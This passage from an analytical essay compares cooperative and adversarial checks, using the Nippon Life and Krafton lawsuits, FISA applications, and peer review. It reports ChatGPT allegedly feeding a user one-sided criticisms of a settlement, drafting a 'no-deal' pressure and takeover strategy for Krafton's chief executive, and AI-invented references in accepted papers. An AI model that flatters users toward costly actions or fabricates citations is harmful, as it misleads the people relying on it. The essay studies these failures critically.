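Stanford Law School treats the gaslighting exchange as a clear example of sycophancy, in which Dela Torre signalled the conclusion she wanted and ChatGPT gave it to her. On this view, sycophancy turned an explanation of her position into a plan to go back to court.

That reading is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. Nippon paraphrases the exchange without quoting it, so it is unclear how Dela Torre worded her question, whether ChatGPT mentioned the release, or whether a neutral user would have received the same answer. She wanted to challenge the settlement before she consulted ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not give her the idea.

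A more basic fault in ChatGPT's alleged answer is that none of its three criticisms addresses whether the release was binding. They all concern how the letter treated her. They gave her a reason to distrust the letter without testing its legal claim, which could be right even if the tone was cold.

She had some reason for doubt, because her lawyer had helped negotiate the settlement she was complaining about and was partly defending his own work. A good answer would have pointed this out, explained what a release does and suggested taking the agreement to a different lawyer. That lawyer would have been a second cooperative check, with no stake in the first lawyer's work.

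### Nippon's case against OpenAI

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement contract, helping Dela Torre abuse the court process and practising law without a licence. It asks for $300,000 in compensation, $10 million in punitive damages and an order barring OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. Kalish (2026) reports in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that the suit was still pending in October 2026.

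The interference claim requires Nippon to show that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally persuaded Dela Torre to break it. Nippon argues that OpenAI knew because Dela Torre had told ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT encouraged her in order to keep her using the product. Both arguments are open to dispute, because a company does not obviously know what users type into its chatbot, and aiming to keep users engaged is different from intending to break a particular contract.

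Illinois has one law against unlicensed people practising law and another, from 1917, against corporations doing so. Nippon based its licensing claim on the first, although Kalish calls the 1917 law "the obvious fit". A win on this claim would not establish that ChatGPT was sycophantic because, as Stanford Law School points out, drafting court papers for someone can count as practising law whether or not the drafter flatters them.

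Nippon also notes that OpenAI changed its terms on October 29, 2025 to prohibit using ChatGPT for tailored legal advice. Dela Torre had already been using it that way for more than nine months. The change puts the responsibility on the user.

### Krafton and the $250 million payout

The Krafton case has been through a trial, so its facts are much better established. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million at once and promised up to $250 million more if the studio's revenue was high enough, an arrangement called an earnout. The judge, Vice Chancellor Will, sets out the formula in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (2026). Krafton owed $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million, so the studio would earn the full $250 million with revenue of about $150 million.

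The contract also left the studio's two founders and its chief executive, Ted Gill, in control of its operations, including release dates. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious wrongdoing, such as a felony or intentional dishonesty.

By May 2025 the studio was preparing to release an "early access" version of *Subnautica 2* in August, an unfinished game that players could buy and comment on. Krafton's finance team expected an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. It put the studio's value to Krafton at about $93.5 million. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, felt he had overpaid and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover".

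Several of Kim's employees saw problems with blocking the release. Krafton's creative director thought it would be better to release the game that year. An employee assigned to support the studio told a colleague that people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay. Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, gave the clearest warning. On June 2 she told Kim that Krafton would probably still owe the earnout even if it dismissed the executives with cause, and that dismissing them risked a lawsuit and damage to the company's reputation. Krafton's legal department had joined the discussions by then, but the recorded warning came from Park.

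Kim turned to ChatGPT, which agreed with Park. He told her that ChatGPT had said the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He complained that Krafton was stuck with "a contract under which we can only be dragged around". Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the log of this conversation.

He then asked for help with tactics. At ChatGPT's suggestion he set up a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. He also asked what to do if the negotiations failed, and ChatGPT wrote a strategy for a "no-deal" scenario. It advised Krafton to:

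- tell the public that its priority was quality and the trust of fans;
- lock down the studio's publishing rights and its access to the game's code;
- prepare legal memoranda, log all communications and consult outside experts;
- combine pressure with incentives, so that moderates in the studio would push for a compromise.

Will found that Krafton followed most of these recommendations over the next month. It posted a message on the studio's websites falsely claiming that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the game's development again. It took control of the game's page on Steam, the online store where the studio planned to sell it. Its legal department prepared a letter demanding that the founders return to their old roles. On July 1 Krafton dismissed Gill and both founders, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early.

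A representative of the studio's former shareholders sued nine days later. Krafton dropped its original reason and argued instead that the founders had hidden how little they now worked, and that all three had secretly downloaded company data. Will rejected both arguments. Krafton had known about the founders' reduced roles for months. The downloads were wrong, but the three had made them to protect the studio's work during the takeover and did not intend to deceive anyone.

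On March 16, 2026, Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill and restore his control over the release. She also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the time Gill had been out of his job. She left any damages for a second stage of the case.

### What the Krafton opinion shows about the chatbot

Will wrote that Kim had "consulted an artificial intelligence chatbot to contrive a corporate 'takeover' strategy". The plan was evidence that Krafton's real aim was to avoid the earnout, but Will did not rule on the quality of ChatGPT's advice. Krafton lost because the dismissals broke the contract, and they would have broken it even if a human consultant had proposed the plan.

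The opinion is also weaker evidence of sycophancy than a short summary of the case might suggest. When Kim asked whether he could cancel the earnout, ChatGPT gave him an accurate but unwelcome answer. It became useful to him when he asked how to pressure the studio. A chatbot can help with a bad plan because it follows instructions, without changing its view of the facts to please anyone. Showing sycophancy would require evidence that ChatGPT softened its assessment of the contract as Kim made his wishes clear, and the opinion does not include his prompts.

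Even so, the result for Kim was similar. The parts of the strategy that Will quotes contain no reminder that the contract gave the studio control over the release. An adviser who had just told a client that a contract bound him would be expected to repeat the point when the client asked how to take control anyway. Kim also had human support. When talks with Gill stalled in late June, Krafton's head of strategy, Richard Yoon, told Kim that it "might actually be easier to just do a takeover".

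The lawsuit gave the studio's side access to the strategy, which it could not have seen in June. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that executives' conversations with AI may lack the legal protection given to conversations with a lawyer, so an opponent may be able to obtain them as evidence. This makes it easier to prove afterwards what an executive was trying to do, but it helps stop a plan at the time only if the prospect of disclosure makes executives more careful.

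### What late correction cost

In both cases the cooperative check found the error before the user acted on it, but had no power to stop the user.

| | Dela Torre | Krafton |
|---|---|---|
| Own adviser objects | January 7, 2025 | June 2, 2025 |
| User acts | From January 22, 2025 | Lockout in June, dismissals on July 1, 2025 |
| Court rules against the user | February 13, 2025 | March 16, 2026 |
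| What happened next | Second lawsuit extended to Nippon on March 10, 2025 | Settlement announced July 1, 2026 |

Dela Torre's lawyer could only advise her, and she was free to dismiss him. Park worked for the man she was trying to dissuade. Nippon and the studio's former shareholders could go to a judge, whose orders were binding, but only after there was something to challenge. Nippon could not object to a conversation it didn't know about, and the former shareholders could not sue over the dismissals until Krafton's intentions were clear.

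The court ruled against Dela Torre only 37 days after her lawyer's reply, but 25 days after the ruling she added Nippon to the second lawsuit. A claimant who loses in court may still believe she is right, and a chatbot can help her draft the next claim the same day.

Nippon puts its legal costs and other expenses at about $300,000, or roughly $3,400 for each of the nearly 90 papers it lists. In American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers, even if it wins, so Nippon has paid most of the cost of correcting the mistake even though it was right about the settlement. It is suing OpenAI to try to recover that money. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* warns that other companies may face similar lawsuits.

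Krafton bore more of the cost of its own mistake because the contract gave the other side strong remedies. On July 1, 2026, it announced that the two sides had agreed to end the lawsuit, but it did not disclose the terms (문, 2026, *크래프톤, '서브노티카' 언노운월즈 전 경영진과 합의*). Gill stepped down again, and the game's developers are to receive much larger bonuses, according to Wilson in *Krafton settles Subnautica 2 lawsuit*. GamingBolt's *Subnautica 2 Studio CEO Departs Again* puts the total at more than $250 million, which Krafton has not confirmed. If that is right, Krafton will pay more than the $191.8 million that Kim had been trying to avoid paying.

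The studio and its players also suffered. The studio spent more than eight months under a part-time chief executive who had never played its games, and some key staff left. Players waited until May 2026 for a game planned for August 2025. The game had sold more than 4 million copies by early July, according to 3DM's *2.5亿美元奖金纠纷落幕！《深海迷航2》获胜 CEO二度离职* (2026). Krafton had forecast that about 1.67 million sales would trigger the earnout.

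A hypothetical calculation shows why an opponent is a poor substitute for an adviser whom people listen to. If advisers recognize 80% of bad plans but persuade users to drop only a quarter of those, they prevent 20% of the harm. If opponents then defeat 90% of the remaining plans, but only after 70% of the harm is done, they prevent 27% of the harm from those plans, or about 22% of the original total. Together the two checks prevent about 42%.

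Now suppose an agreeable assistant makes users half as likely to listen to their advisers. The advisers prevent 10% of the harm. The opponents face more bad plans and prevent 24%, for a total of about 34%. The opponents defeat more plans than before and would look more useful in the court records, even though the two groups together prevent less harm.

### How agreeable advice could block settlements

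Most lawsuits settle, because a trial costs both sides money. Agreeable advice could prevent some settlements by making people too confident of winning.

Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. She thinks she has a 50% chance of winning, so a trial is worth $50,000 minus $10,000 in costs, or $40,000, to her, and she should accept any offer above that. The defendant puts her chance at 40%. He expects to lose $40,000 plus his own $10,000 in costs, so he should be willing to pay up to $50,000. Any settlement between $40,000 and $50,000 leaves both better off than a trial.

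If an assistant convinces the plaintiff that her chance is 70%, she will want at least $60,000. The defendant will still pay no more than $50,000, so they go to trial even though neither the facts nor the law has changed.

Let *D* be the amount in dispute, *p* the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning, *q* the defendant's estimate of that same chance, and *C* the two sides' combined trial costs. A settlement that suits both sides exists only if (*p* − *q*) × *D* ≤ *C*. In the example, *C* is $20,000, so the two estimates can differ by at most 20 percentage points. Even when such a settlement exists, the parties may fail to agree because each wants better terms.

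In larger disputes, a smaller difference can prevent a settlement. If the claim rises to $1 million and the trial costs stay the same, a difference of more than 2 points is enough. Krafton expected to owe $191.8 million. If a trial had cost the two sides a combined $10 million, a figure chosen only for illustration, a difference of just over 5 points would have prevented a settlement.

The condition depends on how far apart the two sides' estimates are, not on whether either is right. If an assistant gave both sides a 70% estimate of the plaintiff's chance of winning when the true figure was 40%, there would still be a wide range for settlement, though the defendant would pay too much. Sycophancy is a particular problem because it pushes the two estimates in opposite directions. If each side's assistant shifts its user's estimate by 10 points in the user's favour, 50% and 40% become 60% and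 30%, and the case no longer settles.

AI can also make settlement harder without any sycophancy, by making it cheaper to sue. If the plaintiff represents herself and a chatbot cuts her costs from $10,000 to $1,000, while the defendant's costs stay the same, she will accept no less than $49,000 at her original estimate of a 50% chance of winning. The settlement range then shrinks from $10,000 to $1,000. Weak claims also become worth bringing, because she needs only a 1% chance of winning $100,000 to break even, instead of 10%.

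Dela Torre's case raises another problem because she had already settled. A defendant who settles is paying for the dispute to end. If one in ten claimants later tries to reopen the case, and each attempt costs the defendant $50,000, settling is worth $5,000 less to him. In the original example, the most he would pay falls from $50,000 to $45,000, which halves the range of possible settlements. Defendants would therefore offer less even to claimants who would never try to reopen a case.

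The Krafton dispute fits the model in one respect. The two sides could not agree in June 2025, when each could still hope that a court would back it, but they settled less than four months after Will's ruling removed much of that uncertainty. However, nothing in the opinion shows that ChatGPT raised Kim's estimate of his chances, and the chatbot's one recorded prediction should have lowered that estimate.

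Evidence about self-represented litigants supports parts of the argument. Two studies that Kalish cites found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of these litigants' filings, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that people without lawyers are the most likely to give a model incomplete or mistaken information and the least able to spot the resulting errors. They cite research in which models silently filled in missing facts and answered anyway 41.1% of the time. They also expect users to trust a wrong answer more when it matches their existing beliefs about the law.

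These findings make overconfidence plausible, but they do not show that people who consult an assistant settle less often. An experiment on advice and disagreement suggests the opposite, since AI advice brought people's views closer together. The effect in real disputes probably depends on how the parties use the assistant. It may give similar estimates to two people who ask a neutral question, but different ones to two people who each describe their own side of a quarrel. A direct test would record both sides' estimates before and after they consulted an assistant, and then track which cases settled.

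## Courts that hear only one side: surveillance warrants

Judges sometimes have to decide after hearing only one side. For example, a police officer asks a judge for a warrant to search a house without telling the owner, who might otherwise empty it first. Such hearings have a judge and court rules but no opponent, so they are the closest available comparison with the lawsuits described earlier.

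The best-documented example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in Washington, which approves wiretaps and secret searches of suspected spies and terrorists. FBI agents and government lawyers made the errors described here without AI, but the errors show how a court handles a slanted account when nobody argues the other side.

### How the court works

Congress created the court in 1978, and its judges also sit on other federal courts. To get an order, the government must show probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or acts for one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). The target is absent because a spy who learned of the application would change his behaviour.

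Many people read a surveillance application before a judge does. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021) describes the steps. An FBI agent sets out the facts, and FBI supervisors and lawyers approve the request. A Justice Department lawyer then drafts the application, the FBI's director or deputy director certifies it, and the Attorney General or a senior deputy signs it. All of these people work for the applicant, so their review is a cooperative check. An order against an American lasts up to 90 days, and the government can apply to renew it.

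Ordinary wiretaps and search warrants also begin with a one-sided hearing, but a defendant may be able to challenge them later in court. Michael Horowitz, then the Justice Department's inspector general, told senators that surveillance orders from this court had not faced such challenges (Horowitz (2019), in *Statement of Michael E. Horowitz*). Unlike an agent seeking an ordinary warrant, an agent preparing a foreign intelligence application had little reason to expect that a defence lawyer might one day read it.

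When a court hears only one side, the law relies on that side's lawyer to meet a duty of candour. In an ordinary lawsuit, a lawyer does not have to volunteer facts that hurt her client, because the other side can find them. In a one-sided hearing, Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct requires her to tell the judge every material fact she knows that would help the judge decide, "whether or not the facts are adverse". But the rule covers only what she knows, so if an agent keeps a fact from her, she can obey the rule and still mislead the judge.

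The FBI has its own rules to fill that gap. In November 2000 the court complained of errors in 75 applications, and the following year the FBI introduced the Woods Procedures. The agent must keep a file of documents supporting every factual statement in the application, and a supervisor must check the file and sign a form. These steps check that each statement has support, but not whether the application omits something. When a statement comes from an informant, the agent only has to show that the informant said it.

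### The Carter Page applications

In October 2016 the FBI obtained an order to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom it suspected of acting for Russia. It renewed the order three times and monitored him for about 11 months in total. A different judge approved each of the four applications.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) drew on more than a million documents and interviews with over 100 witnesses. It found seven significant errors and omissions in the first application and 17 by the last. Investigators found no documentary or testimonial evidence that political bias had influenced the decision to seek the order, but they also received no satisfactory explanation for the errors.

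The first application relied heavily on reports by Christopher Steele, a former intelligence officer whom a research firm had hired to look into Trump's links with Russia. Before these reports arrived, FBI lawyers had considered the case for surveillance a "close call". The application stated that Steele's earlier work for the FBI had been "corroborated and used in criminal proceedings". The agent who handled Steele would not have approved that description. Only some of that work had been corroborated, and prosecutors had never used any of it in court.

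Most of the other errors were omissions. Five of the seven in the first application involved leaving out something that weakened the case. For example, the application didn't mention that the FBI had recorded Page telling an informant that he had "literally never met" Paul Manafort, the campaign manager with whom he was supposedly conspiring.

Page had also been an approved contact of another government agency from 2008 to 2013 and had told that agency about some of the Russian contacts that the FBI now held against him. When the Justice Department lawyer drafting the application asked about this relationship, the FBI agent replied that it was "dated" and outside the relevant period, although the other agency had already told the FBI otherwise. The lawyer asked the question an opponent would have asked, but had to rely on the FBI, the applicant, for the answer.

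The errors accumulated as the FBI learned more. In January 2017 it interviewed Steele's main source, whose account contradicted key claims in the reports. The last two renewals told the judges that this source had been "truthful and cooperative" but did not mention the contradictions, so the interview seemed to support the reports. The Justice Department was also misled, and cited the interview as corroboration in a July 2018 letter to the court.

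Page himself came closest to raising an objection. In the spring of 2017 he told reporters that he had helped American agencies in the past. An FBI supervisor then demanded a definite answer on whether this was true before he would sign the final renewal. Kevin Clinesmith, an FBI lawyer, obtained an answer from the other agency but inserted the words "not a source" into its email before passing it on, and the supervisor signed. Clinesmith later pleaded guilty to making a false statement. Page's comments had prompted a good question, but Page could not see the answer and correct it.

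Horowitz declined to speculate about whether the judges would have refused accurate applications. But the Justice Department later concluded that the evidence no longer amounted to probable cause by the last two applications, if not earlier, according to an order the court released in January 2020.

### How common the errors were

The Page case attracted scrutiny because it was politically contentious, so it cannot show how accurate the average application is. Horowitz's office therefore examined 29 other applications concerning Americans, comparing each with its supporting file. His staff chose them by judgment, not at random, from more than 700 that eight FBI offices had submitted over five years (Horowitz, 2020, *Management Advisory Memorandum for the Director of the Federal Bureau of Investigation*).

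The FBI could not find the original files for four of the applications. The other 25 all had apparent errors or poorly supported statements, averaging about 20 per application. Horowitz did not say which of these mattered. The court ordered the government to identify those that did, and the FBI and the Justice Department went through all 29 applications again, this time accepting support from anywhere in the FBI's records.

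They reported 209 errors in 27 of the 29 applications. They judged four of these, less than 2%, to be material, meaning relevant to whether there was probable cause, and concluded that none had undermined a judge's decision. The four material errors affected three of the 29 applications, or about 10%. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, the other 205 errors included 93 departures from a source document, 42 wrong dates and 38 typing errors.

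These figures could make the process look either careless or basically sound. A wrong date rarely leads to an unjustified wiretap, but the applicant judged the seriousness of its own errors, and three of the four material ones made the target look more suspicious. In one, the application reported that the target had expressed support for an organization but omitted evidence that he had said so to provoke the police.

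The inspector general's staff did not search for omitted facts, the main problem in the Page applications. The table compares their two reviews with earlier checks by the FBI and the Justice Department at the same eight offices.

| | Page review | Sample of other applications | Earlier internal checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 4, all on one person | 29 | 42 |
| Compared with | The FBI's wider records and interviews | Supporting file, then other FBI records | Any support the local office could gather |
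| Errors reported | 17 significant | 209 | About 390 |
| Who judged their importance | Inspector general | FBI and Justice Department | FBI and Justice Department |
| Judged material | All 17 called significant | 4 | None |

The internal checks had been finding many errors for years. Horowitz reports that 39 of the 42 applications had at least one, but FBI headquarters never analysed the results as a whole. The local offices also knew in advance which applications the reviewers would read. A cooperative check can therefore find errors even when nobody has a strong reason to act on them.

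Like citations in a brief, supporting files let a reader compare each statement with a document. The omissions in the Page applications are more like the landlord's one-sided letter, because an application could have a document behind every sentence and still mislead the judge. In May 2020, the Justice Department began reviewing some applications for omissions.

No one has published a comparable audit of ordinary warrants, so these counts do not show how many errors an opponent would have prevented. Approval rates do not show this either. Of 257 applications in 2025, the court granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three outright, according to the Justice Department. The judges changed or refused nearly 40% of the applications, so they do not simply approve whatever they receive, but they can question only the information available to them.

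The surveillance court, hearing only the government's side, repeatedly allowed the National Security Agency to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, three regular federal courts heard both sides and ruled it unlawful. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center for Justice, a critic of the surveillance laws, cites this as evidence that one-sided hearings produce skewed decisions (Goitein (2026), in *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*). The example is suggestive, but the later judges also had the benefit of public debate, and they disagreed even after hearing both sides. A New York trial judge upheld the programme in 2013 before an appeals court reversed him.

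### The appointed advocate

In the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015, Congress gave the court a limited substitute for an opposing side. The court now keeps a panel of outsiders with security clearances who can serve as *amicus curiae*, or friend of the court. A judge should appoint one when a case raises a new or significant legal question, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate, and may appoint one in other cases. The amicus does not represent the target, and the role may be limited to explaining a technology.

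Judges appoint an advocate from the panel only a few times in a typical year, while hundreds of applications go ahead with only the government present. No advocate took part in the Page applications. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* must give the number and names of advocates appointed each year, but it does not measure whether they changed any decisions.

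In 2015 Amy Jeffress, one of the first advocates, argued that the FBI had too much freedom to search intercepted messages for information about Americans. The judge ruled for the government. In 2018 other advocates raised related objections, and Judge James Boasberg found the FBI's search rules inadequate, partly because agents did not have to record which searches concerned Americans. A review court upheld him on that point in 2019, and the FBI changed its rules. The advocates gave Boasberg a developed argument against the government's position, though he might have reached the same view alone.

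Goitein argues that advocates are still left out of too many important cases, see too little of the underlying material and cannot get an appeal when the government wins. A 2024 law made it the norm for them to take part in the court's yearly review of surveillance under Section 702, which allowed the government to target foreigners abroad without individual orders. But it also limited advocates to issues the judge has identified and directed judges to prefer people with experience of intelligence collection. Goitein objects that an advocate is most useful for raising points the judge has missed, and that former officials may share the government's outlook. But an outsider who doesn't understand the technology may miss a flaw in it.

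Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service explains that existing authorizations can remain in effect until they expire, after which the government will generally need a separate order for each target. An advocate seldom sees the applications for these individual orders.

An advocate would not necessarily have caught the problems in the Page applications. An advocate who read only the finished documents would have learned no more than the judges did, and might have received the same misleading answer if they had asked about Page's past. They would have needed the FBI's files. In 2020 the Senate voted 77 to 19 for a proposal to give advocates access to evidence in the target's favour, but the bill containing it never became law.

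### What economists expect an opponent to add

Horowitz's staff had no stake in defeating the applications, yet they found errors that four judges had missed. A court may therefore not need an opponent if it can employ a neutral investigator with full access. Economists have worked out when each arrangement should do better.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986) that a judge can sometimes learn everything from one biased party. Suppose the evidence for a warrant has a strength between 0 and 10. The applicant knows the number and can prove any true statement about it, but cannot lie. If the applicant proves only that the strength is "at least 6", a wary judge treats it as exactly 6, because an applicant with a 7 would have proved "at least 7". The applicant gains nothing by holding back, and so reveals the true number.

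A trusting judge might instead assume that "at least 6" means about 8, the middle of the remaining range. An opponent who wants a low number would then prove "at most 6", and the two statements together would show that the number is 6. Competition can make up for a judge's lack of suspicion if the parties' interests are opposed enough and both know the facts.

The single-party result holds only if the judge knows what the party wants and what information it could have produced. The judges in the Page case knew what the FBI wanted, but had no reason to suspect that its files contained an interview contradicting Steele. The applications also included false statements, which the model rules out. The two-party result has a limit too. If the court had heard from Page, he could have described his past work for the other agency, but not the interview, because he didn't know about it.

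Hyun Song Shin's *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998) compares hearing from two opposing parties with having the arbitrator investigate alone. The parties can withhold evidence but cannot invent it. Even when the arbitrator is as well informed as the parties are on average, hearing from them leads to better decisions, because the arbitrator can learn from their silence.

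A simplified example shows why. Suppose a company and a customer are equally likely to be right, and the company can prove its case 80% of the time when it is right, while the customer can do so only 40% of the time when she is right. A neutral investigator finds the proof 60% of the time and otherwise guesses, which leads to a wrong decision in 20% of cases (0.4 × 0.5). With two advocates, the judge can rule against the company whenever neither side proves its case, because the company would probably have had proof if it were right. The judge then errs only when the company is right but cannot prove it, which happens in 10% of cases (0.5 × 0.2).

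The advantage comes from placing the burden of proof on the better-informed side, so the judge must know which side that is. If the judge guessed whenever neither side proved its case, the error rate would return to 20%.

Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, in *Advocates* (1999), asked who will look for evidence. In their model, there may be evidence for and against a change, and each search takes effort that nobody else can observe. The court decides for one side only if all the evidence found favors that side. If it has evidence for both sides or neither, it leaves things as they are. The searchers' reward depends on the decision, not on how hard they looked.

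Suppose each search costs $1,000 and has a 40% chance of finding something. A single investigator who is rewarded whenever the court makes a change has a 40% chance of earning the reward by searching one side. Searching both sides raises the chance to only 48% (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence found on both sides cancels out. The second search is worthwhile for the investigator only if the reward is at least $12,500, which makes the average payment at least $6,000.

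Now suppose two advocates each search one side and earn a reward only if that side wins. Each has a 24% chance of winning after searching (0.4 × 0.6) and no chance otherwise. A reward of about $4,167 is enough to get both to search, at an average total cost of $2,000. If each search had a 50% chance of success, no reward of this kind would make it worthwhile for the single investigator to search both sides, because the second search would not raise her chance of being paid.

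If each search costs *K* and succeeds with probability *x*, the two advocates cost 2*K* on average. The single investigator costs 2*K*(1 − *x*)/(1 − 2*x*), and using one works only if *x* is below one half. An investigator who has found evidence on both sides would also gain by hiding some of it.

The model describes a position like that of an FBI agent who must both build a case and look for reasons to doubt it. Any doubt the agent finds could undermine the case they have built. But having two advocates offers no advantage if an employer can reward an investigator directly for evidence, whichever side it favours. The inspector general's office was closer to that arrangement, because its job was to find errors and did not depend on any particular decision about Page.

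### Laboratory comparisons

Psychologists have tested some of these ideas by comparing adversarial procedures with inquisitorial ones, in which a neutral person leads the search for evidence. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker ran the best-known experiments with several colleagues in the early 1970s and collected them in *Procedural Justice* (1975).

In one experiment, researchers led some participants to expect that a defendant was guilty before they heard the evidence. This expectation influenced the verdict less when opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did. The result supports having an opposing advocate when a judge already leans toward one side, as a judge who hears only from the government may.

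Another experiment had partly opposite results. Law students could buy facts about a case, either on behalf of one party or for a neutral investigation. Those representing a party with a weak case searched harder than the neutral investigators. This uncovered more facts but made the two sides look more evenly matched than the full set of facts warranted. The neutral investigators gave a more representative picture.

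Participants generally considered the adversarial procedure fairer, but Thibaut and Walker did not conclude that it was always more accurate. Although their work is often cited in support of adversarial procedure, in *A Theory of Procedure* (1978) they recommended that a neutral investigator control the evidence in disputes about what is true. They recommended adversarial procedure for disputes about how to divide benefits and burdens fairly.

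In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues tested which procedure was better at uncovering a fact that one party wanted to hide. An inquisitor's questioning uncovered the fact more often when the other party had no information about it, but adversarial questioning did better when the other party had some relevant information.

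The Page applications omitted both kinds of fact. Page knew about his work for the other agency and could have exposed that omission quickly. He did not know about the interview with Steele's source, so an investigator with access to the files was more likely to find it. An opponent who receives the applicant's files could find both omissions, which is why the proposed change to advocates' access matters.

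These experiments used invented disputes, and the participants had far less at stake than real parties. Their inquisitors also lacked the training and institutional support of judges in countries such as Germany and France, who take a larger part in gathering evidence. The results are better evidence about when each procedure helps than about how many errors either would catch in a real court.

### When one side is richer

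An adversarial contest can also favor the side with more money. A rich party can hire more investigators and experts, and the judge may mistake more evidence for a stronger case. The economist Gordon Tullock also argued that adversarial courts waste resources because much of the spending supports the wrong answer.

Suppose a dollar buys twice as much persuasive evidence for the side that is right, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the evidence. If both sides spend the same amount, the right side wins two-thirds of the time. If the wrong side spends four times as much as the right side, the right side wins only one-third of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

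One reply is that a one-sided hearing is the most unequal contest, since the absent party spends nothing. In this example, an applicant who is wrong always wins if unopposed, but would lose 17% of the time to an opponent with a tenth of the applicant's budget. Public money can narrow the spending gap further, as it does when the state pays for defence lawyers.

But the same weak opponent would also defeat about 5% of sound applications. If wrongly granting an application is as harmful as wrongly refusing one, adding the opponent helps only when more than about 22% of applications are unsound. The formula assumes that the judge takes the evidence at face value, so a judge who allows for the difference in resources could do better.

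A weak opponent can also falsely reassure a judge, as Justice LaSalle found when the other side's papers did not mention the fabricated citations. In a one-sided hearing, the judge at least knows that no opponent has checked the application. If an advocate appears but lacks the time or files to test it, the judge may be less suspicious than if no advocate had appeared.

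## Peer review of scientific papers

Before a journal or conference publishes a paper, an editor usually sends it to a few experts in the same field, who look for faults and advise on whether to accept it. Peer review is closer to a cooperative check than an adversarial one, even though a harsh reviewer can feel like an opponent, because most reviewers lose nothing if a bad paper gets through. Reviewing is nearly always unpaid, and graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of it, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026).

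Unlike a lawyer who exposes an opponent's fake citation, a reviewer who finds one wins no money, and few people learn who found it. A reviewer therefore checks what she needs to form an opinion, plus whatever else she feels obliged to check. The other conditions for a good check are mostly met, since reviewers know the subject, they read the paper before publication, and an editor can act on what they report. But they usually don't see the raw data or laboratory records behind the paper.

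Some reviewers do have a stake in the outcome. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) lists self-serving conduct among the known problems of peer review. A reviewer who competes with a paper's authors may gain from its rejection even if the paper is right, and the editor may not know about the rivalry.

A rival who tries to repeat the work is a much better opponent than a reviewer. Suppose a laboratory reports that a catalyst doubles the yield of a reaction. A reviewer spends an afternoon on the paper and asks for one more control experiment. A competing laboratory spends three months trying to reproduce the result and fails. The competitor has its own data and gains standing if the claim is refuted. It also has to publish under its own name, so the first laboratory can criticize its work in turn. However, this check comes after publication,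 when other people may already be relying on the catalyst, and most papers never attract a rival willing to spend three months on them.

### What reviewers miss

The simplest way to measure a reviewer's catch rate is to plant errors in a paper. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues at the *BMJ*, a medical journal, inserted eight errors into a paper the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. The typical reviewer among the 221 who responded found two errors, or 25%. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. If every reviewer had the same 25% chance of catching each error, only about 10% would have found none, so some reviewers probably read much less carefully than others.

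The experiment also tested two popular reforms. Some reviewers did not see the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many errors they found.

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of about 2.6 to 3 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing. The trial also tested whether training helps. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, later examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

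These rates make peer review look somewhat worse than it is. A reviewer who finds two fatal flaws may recommend rejection without listing the rest. Editors also combine several reports. If three reviewers each catch 25% of errors independently, together they catch about 58%. But reviewers with similar training tend to overlook similar things, so the real figure is probably lower.

### Invented references in published papers

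A reviewer needs little expertise to check whether a reference exists. In 2025, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, told its reviewers to flag references that an AI had made up (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, later scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 invented references, all in papers that at least three reviewers had read. One reference gives its authors as "John Doe and Jane Smith", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others".

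Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classed 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions, 27 as mixtures of real and false details, and four as using a real web link or identifier that leads to a different paper. Ansari argues that reviewers miss such references because a familiar name or a working link reassures them. That may explain some cases, but it doesn't explain why reviewers missed a placeholder like "Firstname Lastname". A simpler explanation is that reviewers often don't read the reference list.

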